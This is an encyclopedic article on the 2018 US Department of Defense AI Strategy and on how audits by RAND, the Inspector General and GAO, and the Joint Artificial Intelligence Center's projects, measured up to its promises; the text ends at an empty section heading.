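# The 2018 US Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy and what became of its expectations

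## What the strategy said and why it was written

The 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy is a plan for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into routine use across the US military. The full strategy is secret, but the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon; also called the Department of War since 2025) released a 17-page public summary, "Harnessing AI to Advance Our Security and Prosperity", on 12 February 2019. It was the Pentagon's first AI strategy (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019). DoD described what it expected AI to do for the armed forces and warned that China and Russia were investing in the same technology. It gave a new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the lead role in carrying out the plan.

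### Project Maven and the National Defense Strategy

DoD has funded AI research since the late 1950s, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. But in April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with recent methods. His memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), started the Pentagon's best-known AI project.

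Maven's first task was narrow. Work wanted software to take over part of the analysts' job of watching drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would organize people to label objects in the footage so that algorithms could learn to recognize them. It would find the computing power to run those algorithms, then fit them into existing military programs in 90-day sprints. The first versions would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst.

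The JAIC's plans drew directly on this work. Dana Deasy, DoD's chief information officer and the JAIC's overseer, called Maven the department's "pathfinder" in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications* (2018) and told a House subcommittee that it had left behind data, tools and templates for buying and testing AI. The Pentagon also lost a partner over Maven when Google, which had worked on the project, pledged in 2018 to do no more work on it. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, then took on helping to draft principles for military AI, and Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018) linked that task to the quarrel with Google.

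The AI strategy is formally an annex to the National Defense Strategy of January 2018, which set out DoD's overall priorities, and it starts from the same premise of competition with rival powers. The National Defense Strategy named AI among the technologies that would let the United States "fight and win the wars of the future". The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), set this beside two events of 2017. In July the Chinese government published a strategy for becoming the world leader in AI by 2030, and in September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "rule the world".

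If DoD wanted modern AI, it would have to get much of it from private companies, which were investing far more in the technology. The Congressional Research Service put DoD's unclassified spending on AI contracts at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and over $800 million in fiscal 2017. US technology companies invested an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016.

### The order of events

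The idea of a central AI office is older than the strategy. The Defense Innovation Board recommended one in October 2016, according to *JAIC*, an article by the AI governance research group GovAI. In April 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis and other officials said that a center for the department's roughly 600 AI projects was coming, MeriTalk reported. Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan approved the classified strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), and on 27 June he signed a memorandum ordering the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC).

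The strategy gave the JAIC its role but did not create the center. Deasy said the order to set up the center and the delivery of the strategy to Congress happened "in parallel", and in the summary DoD referred to the center as already established. The JAIC's existence is therefore not evidence that the strategy worked.

The memorandum also set deadlines and a spending threshold that do not appear in the summary DoD released almost eight months later. Patrick Shanahan gave Deasy 30 days to report back with a list of first projects, which were to start within the following 90 days, and required any AI effort costing more than $15 million a year to be coordinated with the JAIC, according to Inside Government Contracts.

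Congress was working on the same problem. In June 2018 Representative James Langevin complained to a roundtable of "a disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI at the Pentagon, as he recalled that December at the hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the yearly defense policy law, required the secretary of defense to draw up a strategic plan for moving AI into operational use and to define "artificial intelligence" for the department. The secretary also had a year to name a senior official to coordinate the work, as Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018) explained.

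GAO introduces the strategy by citing section 238, which leaves the impression that the law ordered it. The dates do not allow this. President Trump signed the act on 13 August 2018, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported, at least six weeks after Patrick Shanahan had approved the strategy. It is possible that drafts of the bill influenced the Pentagon. In May the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5515* (2018) already contained a proposal for an AI policy and oversight council, and the bill that the U.S. Senate passed had a section with the title that section 238 later carried. But no official described the strategy as a response to the law. Deasy said only that the founding of the JAIC "dovetailed" with section 238. The JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), told senators that officials had used some of the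 section's language to help frame the center's roles. (The general and the deputy secretary are different people.)

In January 2019, the Congressional Research Service described the classified strategy as already issued, but listed a "strategic roadmap" for AI among the tasks that DoD was still carrying out. This is the clearest sign that the strategy and the plan Congress had ordered were separate. The Pentagon most likely wrote its strategy first and later treated it as part of its answer to Congress. DoD released the public summary six months after the law, however, and could take the law into account.

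The White House had more influence on when DoD released the summary. Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019, and DoD published the summary the next day. General Shanahan said the release was "in support of" the order.

### What is in the summary

In the summary, DoD defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Its examples include recognizing patterns and making predictions, whether in ordinary software or in the software that runs a physical machine such as a drone. The definition is so wide that it covers both a program that sorts invoices and one that picks out vehicles in drone video, which makes the military's AI projects hard to count. Congress had written a longer, five-part definition into section 238 that specifically mentions machine learning and neural networks, as the text reproduced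 by Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* shows. DoD kept its own definition, and in March 2020 the JAIC's director confirmed it as the standard for the whole department, according to GAO.

The plan has five lines of effort. Under the first, DoD would launch projects to apply AI to important missions, with priority for systems that take over tedious tasks from people. The second is a common foundation for what the Pentagon calls scaling, the step from a successful trial to wide, routine use. It would include shared data, reusable tools, common standards and computing services, both in the cloud and at the "edge", meaning on or near the equipment in the field. DoD expected the best uses of AI to come from the troops and staff who would use it, far from headquarters, so it wanted to give them the materials to experiment.

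The third line concerns the workforce. DoD promised AI training for everyone from junior personnel to senior leaders, and quicker routes for hiring specialists such as data scientists. The fourth covers partnerships with companies, universities, allies and open-source programmers, including steady funding to keep leading academics in teaching and long-term research. The fifth is ethics and safety. DoD promised to write guiding principles, fund research into AI that is more reliable and easier to explain, and develop better ways of testing it. It had not yet written the principles, which FedScoop called the biggest missing piece. It already had Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

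DoD gave four examples of how it would use AI:

- Situational awareness and decision-making: software would extract information from images and other raw data, and suggest courses of action to commanders.
- Safety of equipment: AI would alert the crews of aircraft, ships and vehicles to dangers they had not noticed.
- Predictive maintenance and supply: algorithms would forecast which parts were about to fail, so that mechanics could replace them in time and depots could stock the right spares. DoD named the F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Bradley armored vehicle among the candidates.
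- Business processes: AI would take over repetitive office work under human supervision.

None of the four is a weapon. On the day of the release, General Shanahan told reporters that the department's adoption of AI did not involve autonomous weapons "right now", FedScoop reported. But Deasy said that the JAIC should support everything DoD does, including "lethality".

The JAIC's tasks closely followed the five lines. It was to deliver working AI quickly, build the common foundation, help with policy and ethics, and assemble a team of experts who would also improve training across the department. It would work mainly through National Mission Initiatives, projects that applied AI to pressing problems shared by several parts of the military. Individual services and agencies would run Component Mission Initiatives for their own problems, with the JAIC's help. In both cases the JAIC would start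 with a prototype, learn from it and help spread what worked. Other organizations, chiefly the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), would continue to do longer-term research.

DoD also wanted the JAIC to coordinate AI work across the department but gave it little power to do so. Deasy told Congress that coordinating the larger projects did not mean the JAIC would control them or their funding. Much of the plan therefore depended on the Army, Navy and Air Force choosing to use what the JAIC built.

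### Four kinds of claim

The strategy mixes predictions with promises, and they need different tests. The most sweeping predictions are about AI itself. In the summary, DoD wrote that AI "is expected to impact every corner of the Department", and it named operations, training, sustainment (the upkeep and supply of forces), force protection, recruiting and healthcare. Looking for AI in each of these six areas would test the prediction, at least crudely, but even one scheduling tool in a military hospital would arguably count as an "impact" on healthcare. Other forecasts are weaker still, because they cover only what AI "can" do or "has the potential" to do. The statement that AI can reduce the risk of civilian casualties is true if it ever does so once, whatever happens in other strikes. The expectation that the most transformative uses would probably come from experiments at the "forward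 edge" is easier to test, because a history of the military's most important AI systems could show it to be wrong.

DoD stated that other nations, "particularly China and Russia", were making significant military investments in AI, and that these investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages". The summary gives no figure for either country's spending and no baseline for the American advantage, though the classified version may have both. Without that information, officials looking at the same rivals could reach opposite conclusions. Lisa Porter, a senior DoD research official, told the House Armed Services Committee in December 2018 that the United States was "actually ahead" but in danger of losing its lead. Asked how one would measure that, Porter pointed first to academic talent. Two months later, on the day DoD released the summary, Senator James Inhofe,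 who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told reporters that "China is ahead of us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

DoD was most emphatic about the consequences of failing to adopt AI. Failure, it wrote, "will result in legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", along with weaker alliances, reduced access to markets and growing challenges to free societies. When GAO restated this passage in 2022, it softened "will" to "could" and "may". The warnings apply only if DoD fails to adopt AI, so if it adopts AI and its alliances hold, that won't show whether they were right. DoD also never said how little adoption would count as failure, so even a slow and patchy effort would not show whether the warnings were right.

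The commitments are the part of the summary that outsiders can best hold DoD to, though some are much more specific than others.

| What DoD undertook to do | What would show whether it did |
|---|---|
| Set out guiding principles for lawful and ethical AI | A published set of principles |
| Build a common foundation of data, tools and standards | A working platform, and the number of teams that use it |
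| Open a central AI portal for prospective partners | The portal itself |
| Offer AI training at every level | Courses, and the number of people who take them |
| Give academics longer-term, stable funding | Grants and budgets over several years |
| "Pioneer" new approaches to testing AI | Published methods, though whether they are pioneering is a matter of opinion |
| Argue for global guidelines on military AI | Talks and agreed texts with other countries |

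Even the firmest of these has no deadline. The summary contains no budget, and most of its numbers are about the past, such as the nearly 100 prototype contracts awarded since 2016 by the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's office for buying commercial technology. The only number about the future is in DoD's prediction that joint projects with universities and companies, in fields such as disaster relief, would "contribute to the development of thousands of new AI experts" for public service over the next decade, or by about 2029. DoD did not specify how many thousands, or how to distinguish experts the projects had helped train from those who would have entered public service anyway.

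## What reviewers and auditors found

### First reactions

By the time DoD released the summary in February 2019, some critics thought the department was too careless about the dangers of AI in weapons, while others thought it was moving too slowly as rival countries pressed ahead. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, wrote that DoD seemed to be trying to answer both groups at once.

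Human Rights Watch, which had helped to found a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons, called for more caution in *Deadly US Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It argued that DoD's promises of ethical use "ring hollow" while the US government resisted a treaty. DoD could replace its rules on autonomous weapons with weaker ones, so policy alone was unlikely to restrain it for long. The Center for Public Integrity objected more narrowly that DoD promised to use AI only when it was safe but did not define precisely how safe it had to be.

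Senator Inhofe thought the United States was already behind on AI but said it was not his top priority. Robert Work, who had started Project Maven, was by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *White House AI Executive Order and DoD AI Strategy* (2019), he said the country was "finally starting to respond" to China's national AI plan, but with separate actions that did not yet amount to a plan of its own. His colleague Paul Scharre called the strategy "unexecutable" without sufficient funding. The Center for Public Integrity noted that neither the summary nor the previous day's executive order proposed any new money.

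Other readers thought the plan's demands for caution and speed conflicted. Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley*, saw an "obvious tension" between the slow work of developing ethical principles and the rapid experiments DoD wanted at the forward edge. Bryson Bort, a technology executive, made the same point as one of four experts whose comments were collected by the National Security Institute at George Mason University (NSI, 2019). He added that DoD's contracts, culture and technology had made quick, step-by-step development difficult, and he expected the first successes in logistics and maintenance. The other three experts were mostly favorable. Jamil Jaffer, the institute's founder, thought the plan "likely to bear fruit in the short-term".

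These people all responded to the public summary within days of its release. They could judge what DoD had promised but had little evidence about whether it could deliver.

### RAND's study of DoD's readiness

Congress had already required DoD's senior AI official, under Section 238, to study the technology and the department's competitiveness in it. In December 2018 General Shanahan asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for DoD, to do the study. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) set out to judge how well DoD could build or buy AI, test it, put it into use and maintain it across the department. On the advice of congressional staff, they looked only at DoD, so their study does not test DoD's claim that Chinese and Russian investment threatened the American advantage.

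The team conducted 59 interviews in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. It also wrote six case studies of DoD's past experience with AI and other technologies, such as drones. It then assessed DoD along six dimensions: organization (including strategy, authority and money), advancement (research and testing), adoption (purchase, use and upkeep), innovation, data, and talent. It concluded that DoD was "significantly challenged across all dimensions".

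The first problem was that the strategy had no baselines to record where DoD was starting from and no metrics to measure progress. Without these, DoD could not tell whether it was getting closer to its goals, and the JAIC would struggle to prove its worth to the leaders it depended on. The AI plans published by the Army and Air Force also lacked baselines and metrics. Their priorities differed too, with the Army concentrating on AI for combat and the Air Force on data and infrastructure.

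Tarraf and colleagues criticized DoD's treatment of the JAIC even more strongly. They thought the center lacked visibility, authority and resources. Many of the people they interviewed did not know what it was for. Some wanted it to be a store of best practices, while others wanted an agency that answered directly to the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary. The team suspected that DoD itself had not decided. The JAIC had no authority to stop a project that did not fit the strategy and could do little more than keep a list.

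The study's evidence on resources is weaker than its main finding suggests. In their summary, the team wrote that DoD had failed to give the JAIC "resource commitments", but in the body of the study they said they had no basis for judging whether the JAIC's budget was large enough. They were concerned about whether the money would last, and they could not establish whether the JAIC could even submit its own budget requests for future years.

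The team offered two remedies. DoD could give the JAIC power over AI budgets and staff in the armed services, which would probably need an act of Congress, or each service could strengthen its own AI office and send a representative to a council chaired by the JAIC's director. The argument for centralizing rested largely on interviews with companies, one of which credited its success to doing so early. But the team conceded that DoD is more like a conglomerate than a single large company, because the services have long been independent. Congress had also just moved power over buying equipment from the Pentagon's central offices back to the services, so the first remedy would probably have required it to change course.

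Some of the most concrete findings were about data, on which the strategy's common foundation depended. An Army database might record the number of tanks at a base without specifying whether the figure covered working tanks, tanks assigned to a particular unit or every tank on the site. Project Maven and the JAIC's early maintenance project had both found poor or missing data to be a primary obstacle. DoD also had no job classification for AI specialists, so it could not easily count the ones it had. The team thought that definitions as broad as DoD's did not help in deciding which spending counted as AI.

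The study's findings on testing partly supported the people who had called DoD careless. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that existing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform safely, particularly in systems where a failure could kill people. They added that this problem was not unique to DoD. They did not examine ethical principles, because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting them.

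### When AI would reach wide use

The team also divided military AI into three overlapping groups and estimated how long each would take, counting from 2019, to reach wide use. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) later restated this forecast briefly in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Kind of use | Examples | Expected time to wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Office work ("enterprise AI") | Finance, personnel and health records | Up to five years (by about 2024) |
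| Mission support | Project Maven, logistics planning | Five to ten years (about 2024 to 2029) |
| Battlefield ("operational AI") | The Patriot and Aegis air defense systems | More than ten years (after about 2029) |

The order is based on how much the user controls the environment, how much data and computing power is available, how fast the system must respond, and how bad a failure would be. A personnel system runs in a secure office with plenty of data, and someone can correct its mistakes. A weapon may have to work with a poor connection while an enemy tries to deceive it.

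Commercial AI was also often built for the wrong goal. Tarraf and colleagues gave the example of software that searches satellite images for missile launchers. Its precision is the share of flagged objects that are launchers, and its recall is the share of launchers present that it finds. Commercial search tools favored precision, but an analyst would rather have high recall, because a false alarm takes only a moment to check and a missed launcher could be far more serious.

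The forecast is hard to refute with single cases because it is about wide use and assumes adequate investment in all three groups. The team allowed that particular battlefield systems could arrive much sooner. Patriot and Aegis were already in service, but the team was estimating how long newer techniques, chiefly deep learning, would take to spread. It also warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

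It also led Tarraf and colleagues to advise the JAIC to concentrate on office uses in its first five-year plan, although DoD's strategy had projected that the most transformative uses would come from experiments at the forward edge. Both could be right if the most transformative uses are also the slowest to arrive. Starting with office uses would also ease the tension that Stanton and Bort saw, because DoD could move quickly where mistakes do little harm while it worked out principles and tests for other uses.

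### How far to trust the study

The JAIC sponsored the RAND study, whose main recommendation was to strengthen the JAIC. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, warned readers about this and added that RAND was not known for challenging the premises of the questions DoD gives it. But the team also criticized the JAIC for having a mission too vague to plan around and no five-year road map.

The team also chose its interviewees partly by who was available, especially in industry, and did not interview the intelligence agencies or the national laboratories. Its review of DoD's AI spending is in an annex that is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether spending matched DoD's ambitions. The government interviews ended in August 2019. That October, Deputy Secretary David Norquist made General Shanahan the senior official for coordinating AI. Tarraf and colleagues mentioned the appointment but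 did not change their assessment. They were probably right, because the JAIC could still only give the services guidance under the new role, as Breaking Defense reported.

DoD did not publicly dispute the findings. Deasy called the study a "thorough and thoughtful critique". A JAIC spokesman told MeriTalk that DoD had "not been standing still" since commissioning it, and had reached some of the same conclusions with Congress. FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* noted that General Shanahan had been more optimistic in September, when he predicted that 2020 would be "a breakout year" for putting AI into the field. He pointed to the JAIC's growing budget.

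### The Inspector General and GAO

DoD's auditors reported next, in the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). They had planned to look for weaknesses in how DoD governed its AI projects but found no department-wide framework to examine, so they assessed the JAIC's progress in building one. By March 2020 the JAIC "Had Taken Few Steps", according to the heading of their finding, though they credited it with hiring staff and adopting ethical principles. At four DoD organizations and two contractors, they also found lapses in basic computer security, such as failing to enforce strong passwords consistently or scan networks for viruses. On the JAIC's behalf, DoD's chief information officer agreed to keep a central record of AI projects and review them regularly.

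In March 2022, GAO compared the strategy with ten features that a complete strategy should have. Seven came from GAO's earlier work on government planning and three from federal standards for internal management. GAO rated the classified strategy and its public summary as one document. It found four features fully present and six partly present.

| Feature | Rating | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | States the main purpose |
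| Goals and objectives | Full | Gives the overall results DoD wanted |
| Ethical values | Full | Makes military ethics and AI safety a priority |
| Workforce | Full | Makes the workforce a priority |
| Problem, scope and method | Partial | No account of how DoD developed the strategy |
| Activities, milestones and performance measures | Partial | Milestones and measures for only some activities |
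| Resources and investments | Partial | No list of the kinds of resources needed |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Partial | Gives the JAIC's role, but not in carrying out the strategy |
| Outside factors | Partial | Covers rivals' progress, but not technological obstacles |
| Risk | Partial | Lists risks, but not how to reduce or respond to them |

These ratings measure whether the document covers a topic, and are little evidence of how well DoD handled it. For example, DoD earned the full mark for ethics by making ethics a priority before it had written its principles, and the mark is not evidence against Human Rights Watch's argument that DoD's promises would not last. The partial marks are more informative because they show what is missing.

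GAO rated nine related plans in the same way, including those of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. None fully covered resources, risk or outside factors. Four plans omitted resources entirely, five omitted risk, and six omitted outside factors. These gaps arose partly because the deputy secretary had ordered the services in September 2018 to write their own AI plans but had not told them what to include.

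DoD officials gave various explanations. A JAIC official said that DoD had not determined the resources when it issued the strategy. This is plausible, since the center was still being set up when the strategy was written, but it means that DoD announced a department-wide transformation before it knew the cost. An Army official said that performance measures normally go in a later order. A Navy official said that the Navy used too little AI to have the data to assess the risks. This explanation is the least convincing, since a plan for a new technology is most useful if it considers the risks before the technology is in use.

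### Did the strategy have metrics?

RAND and GAO seem to disagree on whether the strategy included ways to measure progress. Tarraf and colleagues wrote for RAND that it had no baselines, metrics or "quantifiable measures of value or success". GAO found milestones and performance measures for some of the strategy's activities.

RAND and GAO most likely differ because they read different documents. Tarraf and colleagues at RAND refer to the public summary when they describe the strategy's contents, and it is the only version in their references. GAO also read the classified text. The public summary has no deadlines, so the milestones GAO saw were probably in the classified version. The two may also have been looking for slightly different things. RAND wanted a starting point and measures for the whole transformation, which a strategy could lack while still setting a target for a particular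 project.

RAND's finding therefore holds for the summary, but its study does not show that it holds for the full strategy. This makes only a modest difference in practice, because GAO had access to the classified text and still found that some of the activities had no measures, and the public cannot use secret milestones to check DoD's progress.

### What DoD did about GAO's recommendations

GAO made seven recommendations in 2022, and DoD accepted them all. By August 2026, GAO had closed six as implemented. DoD had replaced the 2018 strategy with a new one in 2023, arranged to review it every year, drawn up a plan for its inventory of AI projects and issued guidance on common AI terms.

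Two of the recommendations that GAO closed as "implemented" produced less than that word suggests. GAO had asked for guidance that included key performance indicators, and RAND had criticized the absence of such measures in 2019. GAO closed this recommendation after DoD promised in its 2023 strategy to establish indicators and issued a process for developing them in 2024, but GAO named no actual indicator in explaining its decision. GAO had also asked for a road map for the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for building AI. DoD supplied one, but later stopped supporting the platform and told GAO that other tools met the same needs.

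The GAO recommendation that remains open is that DoD define the responsibilities of the services and other organizations that work together on AI. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the JAIC in 2022, issued its charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive that was to define the other organizations' responsibilities. DoD then reorganized the office, and the charter needed updating too. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they were still working on both documents and expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation and more than seven years after RAND reported that people inside DoD were unsure what the JAIC was for.

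## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and its successors

### Money and authority

GAO reported that the JAIC's budget rose from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $242.5 million in fiscal 2020 and $278.2 million in fiscal 2021. The center still held only a minor share of DoD's AI money. DoD requested $841 million to develop AI in fiscal 2021, about three times the JAIC's budget, and that request did not cover all of the department's AI projects.

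The Senate confirmed General Shanahan as the first director in December 2018. At the time, the center was under Deasy, the chief information officer. RAND found in 2019 that the center lacked the authority to steer the services' projects. Congress addressed part of this problem in the NDAA for fiscal 2021, which required the director to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense for two years. The act also allowed the center to award new contracts itself, up to a total of $75 million through fiscal 2025.

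That five-year ceiling was little more than a quarter of the JAIC's budget for 2021 alone, so the center presumably still needed other offices to do most of its buying. DoD granted the JAIC the contracting power on 31 August 2021. Three weeks later, the deputy secretary gave its director authority to obtain and reuse data and AI models from across the department. Neither step gave the JAIC control over the services' AI budgets, the stronger of the two remedies RAND had proposed. By December, DoD had decided to replace the center.

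### Predicting engine trouble

Predictive maintenance was one of the JAIC's first National Mission Initiatives and one of the four uses of AI that DoD described in the strategy. DoD spent $78 billion a year on maintenance, according to the JAIC's *Mission Ready*. The center began with the H-60 family of helicopters, which includes the Black Hawk, because several services fly them and a model that worked for one service might work for another.

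The JAIC's partner on the project was the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, an Army unit with unusually good records. Since 2011 the regiment had been collecting its flight and maintenance data in one place, at first to find out what it cost to fly a helicopter. Jason Slusser recounted in *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment* that, at the project's opening meeting, the regiment could show that one type of engine caused more expense, lost missions and repair work than any other part of its MH-60M fleet. The JAIC therefore picked a single fault in that engine, the "hot start", in which it overheats while starting up.

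Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a model on data from the helicopters' flight recorders to find combinations of temperature, pressure and engine speed that tended to come before trouble, and to estimate the probability of a hot start. The regiment looked after its aircraft so well that the data contained few failures to learn from. The team got around this partly by building the physics of the engine into the model, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). The regiment's programmers then put the model on their network, and later on a laptop that crews could connect to a helicopter in places with poor communications.

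The JAIC wrote that by July 2020 the regiment was using the predictions to plan repairs and to keep doubtful engines off critical or remote missions. Slusser, a maintenance officer in the regiment's parent command, wrote more cautiously that it was still "working to operationalize" the model. The two accounts may differ only in timing. Neither they nor Carnegie Mellon University's account gives the number of hot starts the model caught, the number of false alarms, or any change in how often the helicopters could fly. The one large figure the university mentioned, a potential saving of more than $100 million a year, came from its earlier work on Air Force F-16s.

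When the JAIC asked companies for help in May 2020, it was open about the obstacles. Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* (2020) lists them: old aircraft records were incomplete or wrong, models trained on them were hard to run on live data, and mechanics needed predictions they could trust. Slusser's example of the first problem, "dirty data," had an ordinary cause. Mechanics had filed many faults under a generic code or the wrong one, so the regiment had to write a second program that read their typed descriptions and corrected the codes.

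The JAIC's project with the university ended in September 2020, though the researchers continued the work for the Army. The center turned to a model that predicted which aircraft would need unusually long overhauls, and demonstrated a first version in February 2021. In *Don't Get Ahead of the Data*, McGinn, Beutel and McMartin (2022) reviewed this and other DoD pilot projects in predictive maintenance. They called the early results "generally promising" but thought the data too complex and varied for quick success.

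The engine model got past the demonstration stage, as it was supposed to under the strategy, but there is much less evidence that it spread. The JAIC had meant to share it across DoD, but its own account names no second unit that adopted it. Responsibility for predictive maintenance was also still unsettled years later. GAO's *Military Readiness* recommended that the Air Force put one body with enough authority and money in charge. The Air Force had chosen one by January 2024, but told GAO that it still had to create the policy and funding to support it.

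### Mapping wildfires

The disaster relief initiative has a clearer result. According to JAIC (2019), crews fighting California's wildfires often received new maps only once or twice a day, and a map could be eight or more hours old when it arrived. National Guard drones were already filming the fires, but people needed three to six hours to go through the footage, according to Freethink's *Predator drones are using AI to create faster fire maps*. The JAIC hired a company, CrowdAI, to automate this step. CrowdAI's software, FireNet, picked out burning areas in the drones' thermal video and joined them into a map that firefighters could see on their phones. This took about half an hour, according to Freethink.

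The California Air National Guard and the state fire service used FireNet continuously through the 2021 fire season, according to CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022). Raj (2023), presenting for the company, described it as still in use. CrowdAI was selling the product, but its claims are specific and the state could easily have contradicted them. It is harder to find evidence that FireNet saved lives and property, as the JAIC had predicted, and faster mapping alone does not prove that it did. The JAIC had also planned to offer FireNet to Guard units in other states, but Raj still described it as a tool for California.

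CrowdAI said that Congress took disaster response away from the JAIC in 2020. If so, the center's most visible success continued after its involvement ended. The Department of Defense announced that the JAIC also helped sponsor a public competition in assessing disaster damage, for which the organizers released a dataset that other researchers could use.

By June 2021 the JAIC had six mission initiatives. In February 2022 GAO put the center's investment since fiscal 2019 at about $610 million and judged it too soon to assess whether its current efforts were working. The JAIC had planned to report its first quantitative performance measures by December 2021, but DoD ordered the center's replacement that month.

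### From building AI to helping others build it

GAO found that the JAIC had begun by running AI projects itself, but by 2021 it mainly offered other DoD offices technical help, advice and ways to buy AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, supported this approach because one center could not build AI for every user in the department.

The new services addressed some of the obstacles the helicopter project had run into. The JAIC prepared contracts that any DoD office could use to hire companies to clean and label its data or test its AI. It set up Tradewind, a marketplace meant to cut the time between identifying a need and signing a prototype agreement to 30–60 days. It also planned to send teams of specialists to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations around the world.

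Use of the JAIC's tools was voluntary. JAIC officials told GAO that they did not want to stifle expertise the military services already had, and hoped that simple, widely available tools would attract users. This was a sensible policy for a center that could not give orders, but it made the JAIC's influence depend on other organizations' choices. GAO surveyed 39 organizations between June and October 2021, and respondents rated about half of their working relationships with the JAIC in the lower two of four grades of collaboration. Only 24 percent of respondents used the strategy's definition of AI, although it was the department's official standard. Half used a newer definition from an act of Congress.

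### The Joint Common Foundation

The Joint Common Foundation was the JAIC's attempt to build the shared base that DoD had promised for scaling AI. Without one, each AI program had to set up its own computing platform from scratch. The Foundation, which one official called an "AI sandbox", was meant to let developers in any service log in to a secure cloud, find data and algorithms left by other teams, and use them to build and test new models.

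The JAIC started work on the Foundation in 2019 and opened it in March 2021, for unclassified work only. Anyone with a DoD identity card could join. In July 2021 it had 100 users and seven projects, according to GAO. That was very few users for a department of DoD's size, and DoD had expected AI development to spread well beyond a few specialists. Advana, a data platform that began in the Pentagon comptroller's office, had at least 20,000 users in 42 DoD organizations that October, although the Foundation was new and building AI models is more specialized than analyzing data.

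Officials blamed the pandemic, the budget and contract trouble for delays. In July 2021 DoD canceled a cloud-computing contract reportedly worth $10 billion over ten years, and the JAIC could no longer give a date for finishing the Foundation. The Army had begun its own AI platform, Coeus, before the JAIC began the Foundation, and the Air Force already had cloud and software tools, some of which the JAIC borrowed. DoD did not plan to make anyone use the Foundation, so the Foundation had to be more attractive than the platforms the services already controlled.

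Officials told GAO that by January 2023 they had merged the main parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana. In a September 2025 memo, the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, confirmed that DoD had discontinued support for the Foundation. It also said that individual users and various programs across the department had tested and adopted the tools that replaced it.

GAO accepted this answer, but its published account does not identify the tools or give the number of users. DoD had promised more than tools. It built the platform it had committed to, but kept it running for only a few years. Separate products could serve each team well without giving teams the shared data and standards they needed to build on one another's work. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, was still warning that no AI system would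 succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order".

### The merger of 2022

AI depends on data, yet in 2021 several DoD offices divided the two between them. The JAIC handled AI, the chief data officer handled data policy, and the comptroller ran Advana. The Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists, took on urgent software problems. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks thought that these offices had made progress but needed "stronger alignment and synchronization", and decided to put them under one senior official. The two memoranda in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) set out the steps:

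- On 8 December 2021, Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who would report directly to the deputy secretary. The new office would succeed the JAIC and supervise the Defense Digital Service.
- On 1 February 2022, the office began work under an acting head, John Sherman. It took over the JAIC's contracting power and access to data, and Hicks added Advana to the merger.
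- By 1 June 2022, the office was to be fully operational. It reached that point during 2022, DefenseScoop later reported.

The merger gave the department's AI chief a more secure position near the top of the Pentagon. The JAIC had reported directly to the deputy secretary under a legal provision that lasted only two years. Hicks later said the aim was an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

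The new office did not clearly put one official in charge. By law the chief data officer still had to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks could move the data staff into the new office but could not change who their chief reported to. She asked the CDAO to draft a proposal for Congress to fix this. JAIC officials told GAO in December 2021 that the changes concerned reporting lines, which suggests they did not expect their work to change much. Hicks also wanted a charter ready for approval by 1 June 2022, but the CDAO did not issue one until November 2024.

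### Under the research chief

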